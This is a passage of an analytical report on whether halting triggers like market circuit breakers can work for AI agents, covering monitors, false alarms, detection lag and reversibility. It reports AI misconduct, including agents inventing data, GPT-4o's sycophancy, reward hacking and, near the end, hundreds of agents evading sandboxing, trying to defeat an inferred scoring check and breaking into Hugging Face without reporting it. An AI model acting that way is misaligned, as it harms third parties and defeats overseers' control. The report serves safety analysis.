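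Investigating after the fact is slow. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which gave the regulators' full findings on the flash crash, did not appear until September 30, although everyone knew the day and almost the minute to look at. The regulators' staffs complained about the volume of data and its different formats. They also missed the London trader Navinder Sarao. In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged him with spoofing the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Researchers still disagree about how much his fake orders contributed to the crash.

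The objection that the contrast with AI is overdrawn is therefore partly right. Hidden harm is no reason to think that AI agents are beyond control, since markets function despite it. But markets control such harm through surveillance and enforcement, which require complete records that tie each action to someone a court can punish, and harm that can be remedied later. They don't require a trigger or a safe state. Most market manipulation can be remedied later, because the victims lose money and a court can order someone to pay it back.

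## What could trip a halt when an AI agent's harm is spread out or new?

A general-purpose agent makes it hard to meet conditions 1 and 2, which require a measurable quantity that tracks the harm and a range of values known in advance to be dangerous. An airliner's computers can monitor the angle of attack, but an agent with access to a company's email, files and payments can do harm in many unrelated ways. It might send customer records to the wrong person, pay a false invoice, delete a database or give bad legal advice, and no single measurement would rise in all four cases.

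The same steps can also be harmless in one run (one attempt by an agent at a task) and harmful in the next. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent told to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves a working file and sends a message. It has done its job if the message contains only the summary, but it has caused a leak if the message also contains the raw customer data. A log of the tools it used would look the same in both cases.

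Harm can also come from several agents even when none of them takes a clearly wrong step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, call this "diffuse causation". They also describe a case from the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents there were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each agent lost more than eight hours.

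Creating a file, searching a mailbox and messaging a colleague are all normal office work, so the agents crossed no limit that anyone would have set beforehand. A remedy is easy to name afterward. Reid and colleagues suggest labeling each shared file with who created it and on what evidence, which would be a new kind of measurement. Stock exchanges surprised by a crash could move a threshold on a scale they already had, but after a new kind of harm from an agent, engineers may first have to work out what to measure.

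The problem also affects companies that want to approve an agent before using it. Conventional risk assessment starts from a full list of what a system will do, and Reid and colleagues point out that the possible activities of a general-purpose agent are "by construction, not enumerable". Many of these agents never leave the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behavior they cannot describe.

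### What has stopped harmful AI systems so far

If good triggers for AI harm were common, the public record should contain many cases in which one worked. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) looked for such cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each read the same reports on 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did), and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez wrote the questions beforehand and settled the models' disagreements partly by fixed rules and partly by rereading the cases.

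After Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Companies, government agencies, courts or infrastructure providers stopped the system in 209 incidents. An automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it in the other 32, under 3% of all incidents.

That percentage probably understates how often automatic cutoffs work, because a cutoff that acts early leaves little harm to report. The database also favors recent and highly visible harms such as deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people.

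In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but some part of it was missing. Perez sorted these by whether the missing part was legal or institutional authority, or a technical means that someone would have had to build:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share with authority missing |
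|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, belongs to the first group. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and anyone running it could have switched it off, but the courts that heard the challenges did not halt it. The fatal crash of a Tesla driving on Autopilot in 2016 belongs to the second group. The car's cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, so no signal triggered the available brake.

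The coding covered whether someone could have stopped the system, not whether anyone could have recognized the harm in time, so the table does not establish that triggers are a problem mainly for physical harm. When a model codes an incident from news reports, its input already includes the fact that something went wrong. That may be why neither the coding nor Perez's corrections left any incident in the category "not feasible even in principle".

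One coding rule also affected the result. It assigned deepfakes and similar content to missing authority because the main thing missing for victims was a legal duty to remove the material, although the same instructions acknowledged that nobody can reliably screen such content before it spreads. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Someone looking for something that could trigger a halt would move many of those cases to the technical column.

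The language models' coding was also more reliable on some questions than on others. The two models agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often match. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on what stopped the system and 0.32 on feasibility. Perez also reread 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five.

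The finding that most systems kept running without a stop is more reliable than the split between law and technology. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop. But the data contain few AI agents of the kind this report covers. Perez counted 120 incidents as agentic, a category that includes self-driving cars and robots. Of the 30 agentic incidents in which the technical means were missing, only six involved software agents.

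### Four proposed proxies

Since nobody can measure harm from agents directly, some researchers propose measuring unusual activity instead. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for a future controlled market in which many agents trade services with one another. The breakers would respond to a rapid rise in transactions between agents, to one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and to the rate at which agents create new tools. They would start with higher fees or rate limits for the agents concerned and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Trading would resume fully once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained. The paper gives no thresholds and reports no tests.

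A circuit breaker that trips on a jump in transactions would catch a runaway loop. For example, one energy retailer might cut its price slightly, causing a huge number of shopping agents to switch to it at once. The retailer then raises its price to meet the demand, and the agents all move to the next cheapest one, which does the same. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of cycle, and each round would produce a burst of transactions. But the breaker would miss a fraudulent transfer of a million dollars, because that is only one transaction. It could also miss price-fixing, since sellers that hold prices high may well trade less than before. A holiday sale or a common payday would trip it even though no harm had occurred.

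Measuring the concentration of resources is meant to catch dangers such as an agent that keeps copying itself and renting more computers. It would miss a shortage to which every agent contributes a little. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a team of agents shares a daily allowance for an online service, and each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task. No agent takes an abnormal share, but the allowance runs out early and all of them stall, including those that used little.

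The measure also depends on knowing who owns which agent. If 100 agents each use 1% of the computing power in a market, none of them stands out, but a company that secretly runs 40 of them controls 40%. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Harmless activity can also look concentrated, as when a weather service rents a lot of computing power before a storm.

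A burst of new tools, the programs that an agent can call (such as a currency converter), could trip a halt because it could mean that agents are gaining abilities faster than anyone can check them. But an agent can do a lot of damage with an ordinary email tool, and an attacker who plants instructions in one popular tool doesn't raise the count of new ones. Coding agents also now write tools routinely. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that, among tools developers offer to agents through public servers, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Unless the total number of tools shrank, the number that AI helped to write grew at least tenfold, so a threshold based on early 2025 would soon have been tripping constantly. The exchanges' 1988 limits became outdated in the same way, but over eight years.

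Tomašev and colleagues also suggest thresholds for sudden growth in what agents can do together, including how fast an agent creates new agents and whether benchmark success rates jump. A company could trip the benchmark threshold the day it upgraded its agents to a better model.

Reid and colleagues propose a fourth measure, correlated behavior across a population of agents. A marketplace would look for prices that move together, bids that reinforce one another, and large groups of agents that switch suppliers at once. These signs could trigger a pause or a rate limit. There is some evidence that the measure can track a real harm. After German gas stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% where two or three sellers competed, even though the algorithms had no way to communicate. These algorithms were not language models, but AI agents that learn to avoid price wars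 could produce the same pattern.

A measure of correlation between agents would miss a lone agent that leaks a file. It could also miss agents that divide up the work, with one collecting passwords and another using them a week later. Agents also often act alike for innocent reasons. If the wholesale price of gas goes up, every seller raises its price, and the marketplace would need data on the sellers' costs to tell whether they colluded. Many agents also run on the same few models, which makes them behave alike even when nothing is wrong.

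All four measures work best against fast harm involving many agents, which is the kind exchanges built their breakers to stop. They do little about an agent that quietly does the wrong thing once. Unlike a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which is already a loss to the people who hold the stocks, whatever caused it, a doubling of transactions hurts nobody by itself. These proxies are therefore a better reason to investigate activity than to halt it, and the small first steps in Tomašev and colleagues' design suit that use.

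### False alarms among a million runs

Alternatively, a monitor could check each agent's run separately and flag those that look harmful. This would catch a single agent that leaks a file, but when harm is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags false alarms.

Suppose that agents complete a million runs a day and that 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Then:

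- harmful runs flagged: 95% × 10 = 9.5
- harmless runs flagged: 1% × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

The monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms a day for 9 or 10 true ones, so about one flag in a thousand is correct. If every flag halted a run, the company would interrupt 10,000 customers a day to stop 9 or 10 harmful runs. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each flag, the work would take about 830 hours a day and require more than 100 full-time reviewers.

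In general, the share of flags that are correct is

(s × h) ÷ (s × h + f × (n − h))

where n is the number of runs, h the number of harmful ones, s the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. When h is tiny compared with n, the result depends mostly on f. Raising s from 95% to 100% would add half a true alarm a day. For half of all flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 105,000.

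A stock exchange avoids this problem because it monitors one market rather than a million. If its circuit breaker wrongly halted trading on 1% of days, traders would face two or three false halts a year, which they would resent but could tolerate.

A second check on the flagged runs helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. Suppose it also catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The 10,000 false alarms then fall to 100, and about 9 true alarms remain. One person could review those 109 flags in a long working day. But the two checks together miss about one harmful run a day, twice as many as the first monitor alone.

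The outcome is much worse if the second check is confused by the same things as the first:

| Checks | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Second check with independent errors | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Second check that clears only half of the false alarms | 9.0 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Two language models that read the same log are unlikely to be fully independent. Models from different companies had agreed on all five answers that Perez changed. A check that uses other evidence, as Airbus's backup speed estimate does, should do better. For instance, after a monitor flags an email as a possible leak, a program could compare the attachment with the customer database.

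Human reviewers are another kind of check, but Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. A reviewer who sees a thousand false alarms for each true one has good reason to expect the next flag to be false too. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known bad cases into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, and limiting each person's load.

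A company can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer runs. Suppose all 10 harmful runs are among the 20,000 a day that send money or data outside the company. If the monitor checks only those, it raises about 200 false alarms instead of 10,000, without being any more accurate. This works only if the company is right about where the harm will occur (condition 2). The monitor would not check an agent that corrupts an internal database, for example.

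### SafetyDrift and the case for early warning

The best evidence that a trigger can work for agents comes from Dhodapkar and Pishori. Their monitor, SafetyDrift, caught 94.7% of violations in a test, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. Runs averaged about eight steps, so this would leave time to intervene.

SafetyDrift tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules assign each combination one of five risk levels, in rising order: "safe", "mild", "elevated", "critical" and "violated". An agent that has read sensitive data is at "mild". If it then does something irreversible over the network, such as sending an email, it reaches "violated".

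From 285 recorded runs, the researchers counted how often agents moved from each level to each other level. An agent at "mild" had a 13% chance of reaching "violated" on the next step, a 74% chance of staying where it was and a 13% chance of moving to "elevated", from which the chance of a violation was 7% per step. Its chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

13% + (74% × 13%) + (13% × 7%) ≈ 24%

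The same calculation over five steps gives 46%. SafetyDrift calculates this probability separately for each type of task and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. In communication tasks, such as writing to clients, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level.

In a test on 72 further runs, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 that did not, a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 27%. A language model that judged each step on its own did much worse, catching 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagging 38.2% of safe runs. When it could see the last three steps, it caught more violations but also wrongly flagged more safe runs. These results support the idea that the sequence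 of an agent's actions can reveal danger that no single step does.

However, the test was easier than it sounds, because the rules that drive the monitor also determined, for most steps, what counted as a violation. The monitor was therefore largely predicting its own later output. The rules also don't check what an email says. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that an agent that removed all personal details before writing to a client would still count as a violator.

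The type of task also largely predicts whether a run ends in a violation. Across the study's 357 runs, all 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run from the start, regardless of what the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). It would perform about as well as SafetyDrift. The comparison monitors had no information about the type of task, which may explain much of their poor performance.

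A trigger that stops every communication task in effect bans email. A useful monitor would have to distinguish an agent that sends a clean summary from one that sends the raw data, and this test cannot show whether SafetyDrift does so. All the runs also took place in a simulated environment, and the main data came from one model, Claude Sonnet.

More than half of SafetyDrift's test runs were violations, a far higher share than in the earlier example. At the same false-alarm rate, a million runs a day with 10 harmful ones would produce about 118,000 false alarms a day. The real figure would depend on the mix of tasks, and a company that used agents only for debugging would see very few alarms of any kind.

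The twelve rules are also a list of bad states that people wrote in advance, and the list has gaps. An agent reaches "violated" only by taking an irreversible action after it has both used the network and accessed sensitive data or passwords. Reid and colleagues mention a well-known failure in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live production database. An agent that did this without using the network could reach "critical" at most under SafetyDrift's rules. The researchers could add a thirteenth rule for deletions, but only because such a case has already happened.

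### Narrow tasks with good triggers

Some harms from agents are easy to measure, such as an agent getting stuck and repeating itself. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven models tasks that involved reading files and running short programs. Asked for the average profit in a spreadsheet, some agents found the right answer but kept recomputing it until they ran out of turns. The researchers counted an agent as stuck if it made the same tool call three times in a row.

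This trigger is close to the harm, since the repetition itself wastes time and money. When Yu and colleagues replayed recorded failures through a design that included it, they reported that the design could intercept the violations they had observed, with no false alarms on harmless cases. But only one of their four tasks was harmless, and the models dated from 2024 or earlier. The trigger could also halt an agent that has a good reason to repeat a call, such as one that checks every minute whether a file has arrived. And it would miss the AI Village agents if they varied their searches for the missing list. Still, a mistaken halt does little harm here, because someone can restart the agent.

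The amount left in a shared supply is also a good trigger. For the team of agents with a daily allowance, a breaker could track the allowance that remains, rather than any agent's share of it, and slow all of them down if half is gone by mid-morning. For agents that manage the water in a reservoir, it could track the water level, which is also what people want to protect.

In software development, a program can run tests on an agent's code and block a change that fails them. Reid and colleagues note that errors there surface quickly and that software can check the results, whereas legal work needs a qualified person's judgment. Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, so a change that looks secure but has a new kind of flaw can still pass.

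Leaks of data with a fixed format are easier to catch than other leaks. Software can scan outgoing messages for credit card or passport numbers with few mistakes, but it is much worse at catching a sentence that reveals a merger without naming either company. Reid and colleagues recommend such filters as a last line of defense, mainly for structured fields.

These triggers work because the task's owner can define failure in advance and measure it. Companies can make this possible by giving an agent less to do. If an agent only processes insurance claims, a payment above the policy's limit can trip a halt. This check misses false claims for smaller amounts, and it is no longer enough once the agent can also write to customers and change their records. According to Reid and colleagues, companies usually get agents approved by narrowing them in this way, which limits them mostly to routine procedures.

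Even a good trigger can fail if its threshold is out of date. In another of the study's examples, a company mistakenly sets a purchasing agent's spending limit at $20,000 and corrects it to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this.

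## What is lost when the harm shows up late?

Stock exchanges can meet condition 3, acting before the harm is done, partly because the price fall they monitor is also much of the harm. But when an AI agent gives a customer bad pension advice, the log contains only an ordinary message, and the customer may not discover the loss for months.

A simple formula gives the cost of such a delay:

harm done before a halt = harmful actions per hour × (detection lag + response time)

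The response time covers both deciding what to do and doing it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent takes 20 actions an hour, and 0.1% of the actions are harmful. That makes 20 harmful actions an hour. If the company can respond at once, the total depends only on the lag:

| Detection lag | Harmful actions before the halt |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Fewer than 2 |
| 1 hour | 20 |
| 1 day | 480 |
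| 4 days | 1,920 |
| 180 days | 86,400 |

A response that takes a day adds 480 to every row, so a company that responds this slowly gains little from a five-minute lag. A cap on the agents' speed would lower the hourly figure, but the lag would still multiply the lower figure.

The formula assumes that all harmful actions are equally serious and evenly spread over time, which is rarely true. One wrong payment may do more harm than a thousand clumsy emails. If agents pick up one another's mistakes, as the AI Village agents did with the invented contact list, the number of harmful actions per hour also grows during the lag.

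### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

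The problem came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

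Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

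The user ratings failed condition 1 because flattery can raise them. A circuit breaker set to trip on a jump in thumbs-down ratings might never have tripped, and a larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident.

The withdrawal went as follows:

- By Friday, April 25, the update had reached all users.
- Over the next two days, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.
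- Late on Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the effect.
- On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems.

Detection therefore took about three days from the start of the release, and the response took up to two more. The new system prompt was useful because it took effect quickly, while the full fix was still a day or two away. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many of them were harmed.

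GPT-4o was acting here as a chatbot, so any harm came through what people felt or did after reading its answers, not through actions such as sending payments or deleting files. The case is evidence about detection lag, not about how agents act. But incidents with agents can also last for days. A coalition of states called the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's agents, a "days-long breach", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

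Five days is also quick for this type of harm. Ordinary users could see the flattery and complained about it, and OpenAI was watching a new release closely. A change that made the model slightly worse at, say, judging drug interactions would have been much harder for users to notice.

### Harms alleged in court

On October 14, 2026, eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. Between them, the states allege that ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, encouraged delusions, and weakened users' critical thinking (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They have yet to prove these claims. Most of the allegations concern conversations, but Iowa also makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT already has protections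 for children and that it would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Texas sued later that month over harmful advice and addictiveness to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

If the allegations are true, much of the damage happened where OpenAI could not see it. A patient who follows bad medical advice may get worse weeks after closing the chat. A mistake on a tax return may go unnoticed until the tax authority examines it, possibly years later. Critical thinking would weaken so gradually that nobody could say when the harm began, so the detection lag would be hard to define.

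Florida had already sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced that prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation the month before, after reviewing chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. More than a year passed between the shooting and the lawsuit. This gap overstates the detection lag, since lawsuits take months to prepare and a company may learn of a problem long before anyone sues. But a company that relied on court filings to decide when to halt would respond very slowly.

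### Errors that lie dormant

Some mistakes do no damage until someone needs the work. Suppose an agent writes a backup program that skips one folder. The program runs every night without an error message, and the company finds out six months later, when a disk fails and the folder is gone. Similarly, if an agent enters the wrong expiry date for an insurance policy, the error causes no trouble until the customer makes a claim. In both cases the delay depends on when someone needs the work, however closely people watched the agent do it.

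Agents do a lot of this kind of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled traffic from the company's business customers and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls (single uses of a tool). Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Neither figure measures how many dormant errors the agents leave behind.

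An attacker can also plant a flaw in a model's training data that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it, perhaps months after release.

Halting does much less against dormant errors than against a falling market. If the 1,000 agents in the example together write 20 faulty records an hour for 180 days, a halt prevents further faulty records, but the company still has to find and correct the 86,400 already written.

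### Ways to shorten the lag

With a staged release, a company gives a new agent to a few users first, often called a canary group, and then expands in steps. If only 10 of the 1,000 agents run the new version, together they take one harmful action every five hours. With a four-day lag, the company learns of the problem after about 19 harmful actions, instead of the 1,920 that all 1,000 would have taken.

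This reduction in harm depends on waiting out the lag before expanding the release. If the company sees nothing wrong on the first day and extends the release to all 1,000 agents, the remaining three days add 1,440 harmful actions, for a total of about 1,445. OpenAI's rollout also had this weakness, because it finished two days before the problem was clear. Waiting is hardly practical when harm takes months to appear. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, so a harm that took six months to appear would typically surface after the version that caused it had been replaced.

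Small groups also miss rare harm. A company needs about 3 × N uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that happens once in N uses. If one conversation in 100,000 ends badly, the company needs about 300,000 conversations, and someone still has to recognize the bad one. OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before its launch and give direct feedback. Volunteers can describe problems that no rating captures, but people who enjoy testing new models may not resemble the users most at risk.

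Incident reporting shortens the lag when a victim notices the harm and has a reason to complain. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer will probably complain, but a customer who is refunded $500 too much may not. Reports are most valuable when companies share them, because many companies run agents on the same model. Aviation already works this way. The A320 recall of 2025 followed trouble on a single flight.

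Audits of random samples do not rely on complaints. Suppose reviewers check a random 1% of all actions and recognize every harmful one they see. On average, they find the first after 100 harmful actions, whether those take five hours or five months to occur. In general:

average number of harmful actions up to the first find = 1 ÷ (share of actions checked × share of harmful ones recognized)

Reviewing 1% of the 1,000 agents' actions means 200 checks an hour. At five minutes each, that would keep about 17 reviewers busy around the clock. Reviewing 0.1% would need fewer than two reviewers, but the agents would take an average of 1,000 harmful actions before the reviewers found one.

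A language model can check far more tool calls than a person can. In the Anthropic study, Claude classified 998,481 randomly chosen calls by risk, autonomy and other features. The researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. Claude also judged each call in isolation, which would make it hard to spot a leak that builds up over several steps, like those in the SafetyDrift runs.

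An audit of recent actions finds only harm that is already visible in the record. To find delayed harm, reviewers can sample older actions and check how they turned out, for example by restoring a random selection of last month's backups. If they do this every month with a large enough sample, they should catch a widespread fault in the backup program within a month or two rather than six.

### Which actions can be undone?

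When a safeguard comes too late, exchanges can cancel trades, as they did after the flash crash. FINRA oversees US brokers, and its rule *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* lets an officer void a trade whose price was clearly wrong. For a stock that the price bands do not cover, the price must be at least 10% away from the last sale if the stock trades at $25 or less, and at least 3% away if it trades above $50. These thresholds double outside normal hours. The officer should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade, and no later than the start of the next trading day.

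The same rule covers errors that last several days because traders badly misread information about a stock's issuance. FINRA can then void all the resulting trades except those that have already settled, meaning the shares and money have changed hands. US stock trades normally settle after one business day.

A similar deadline applies to the work of agents. If people can undo an action only within a certain window, and the window is shorter than the delay, then

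harmful actions that stand = harmful actions per hour × (detection lag + response time − undo window)

If the company detects the harm after four days, responds immediately and can undo only the last day's actions, it can reverse the last 480 of the 1,920 harmful actions but not the other 1,440. Reversal therefore works best when detection is already fast.

For agents, the window varies with the action:

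| Action | How to undo it | When the window closes |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code | Restore the earlier version | When other work depends on the edit |
| Changing a customer record | Restore it from a backup | When someone acts on the wrong record |
| Ordering goods | Cancel the order | When the seller ships them |
| Paying an invoice | Ask the bank or the recipient to return the money | When the recipient has spent it or refuses |
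| Emailing private data | Ask the recipient to delete it | Once the recipient has read or copied it |

Anthropic's study is somewhat reassuring because only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If harmful actions were irreversible equally often, only about 15 of the 1,920 harmful actions would be. The true number is probably higher, because people are less likely to count a mistake as harmful if they can easily correct it. Software engineering, which makes up a large share of the sample, also lowers the average because programmers usually keep old versions of their code. Claude judged whether each action looked reversible when the agent took it, but many actions become harder to reverse as time passes.

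Even when a harmful action is reversible, someone has to find it first. In four days the 1,000 agents take 1.92 million actions, and only one in a thousand is harmful. Restoring the database to its state four days earlier would remove the harmful changes, but it would also remove every correct order and payment since then. An exchange can identify bad trades by their distance from a reference price, but no such number exists for bad advice or a wrong customer record. If the company logs which agent made each change and for which task, it can at least limit the search to the agents that ran the faulty version.

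Exchanges now rely less on canceling trades after the fact. Since October 2022, trades inside the price bands normally stand. NYSE Arca, one of the exchanges that made this change, argued in the Federal Register (2022) that the bands could offer better protection because they prevent bad trades. Traders also benefit from knowing that a completed trade will not be canceled later.

The exchanges kept a few exceptions for cases where the bands themselves are wrong. In one of NYSE Arca's examples, a company merges every ten of its $5 shares into one, which should be worth $50, but the stock still opens at $5. The system then correctly calculates a band of $4.50 to $5.50 around the wrong price. An officer can still cancel trades at those prices by using $50 as the reference.

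Someone with the power to reverse a transaction may choose not to. In November 2026 the price of bitcoin in Canadian dollars on the crypto exchange Kraken plunged to C$24,250, far below its price elsewhere, and Kraken let the trades stand, according to Smith (2026), in *Kraken to Honor BTC/CAD Trades After 70% Price Dislocation*. Canceling them would have taken bitcoin from buyers who had broken no rule. A company that wants to reverse an agent's purchase faces the same problem, because the seller may have relied on the sale in good faith.

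## Can the trigger be trusted when an AI agent can affect what monitors see?

Logs and audits shorten the detection lag only if the record of what an agent did is accurate. Condition 4, that the controlled system does not tamper with the signal, holds for an airliner because its sensor errors are accidental. But an AI agent writes most of its own log, and its training may have rewarded it for text that looks good to a grader.

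Training can have this effect without anyone intending it. As with the GPT-4o update, developers adjust a model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader mistakenly gives a cheat a high score, the adjustment makes the cheat more likely too. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an example from an August 2026 OpenAI technical report, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a reward for the perfect match.

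Cheating spreads faster when the task is hard. If a cheat always earns the reward, then

share of rewarded attempts that are cheats = c ÷ (c + (1 − c) × p)

where c is the share of attempts that cheat and p is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is a cheat. If honest attempts succeed half the time, cheats make up 0.2% of the rewarded attempts. If honest attempts succeed 1% of the time, the figure is 9%. On a task that nobody can do honestly, every rewarded attempt is a cheat.

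Markets are a closer comparison to AI agents than aircraft are, because traders know a circuit breaker's threshold and may rush to sell before the price reaches it (the magnet effect). But a trader who wants to push down the S&P 500 has to sell real shares, and other traders can profit by buying them if the price is too low. A spoofer spends very little, because he cancels his orders, but the exchange still records them. An agent gives up nothing by writing a false line in its log, and nobody earns money by correcting it. Traders also mostly compete, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026.

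### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a target program and bring back a secret string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, which was meant to isolate it from the other agents and the internet.

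The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning during runs. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

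Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. Starting on July 8, they left messages for one another on a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and used the same service to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

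The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not set up. Unlike traders, who react to a threshold in a published rule, these agents reacted to a check they had only inferred.

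About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. METR had software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

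The agents ran their own code in 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and copied four private code repositories. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found that between three and six agents considered reporting the misconduct to a person, but none reported it.

The attack had already faded when Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. Early on July 12, a large share of the runs had ended at the same moment, including those of the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but could not establish the cause.

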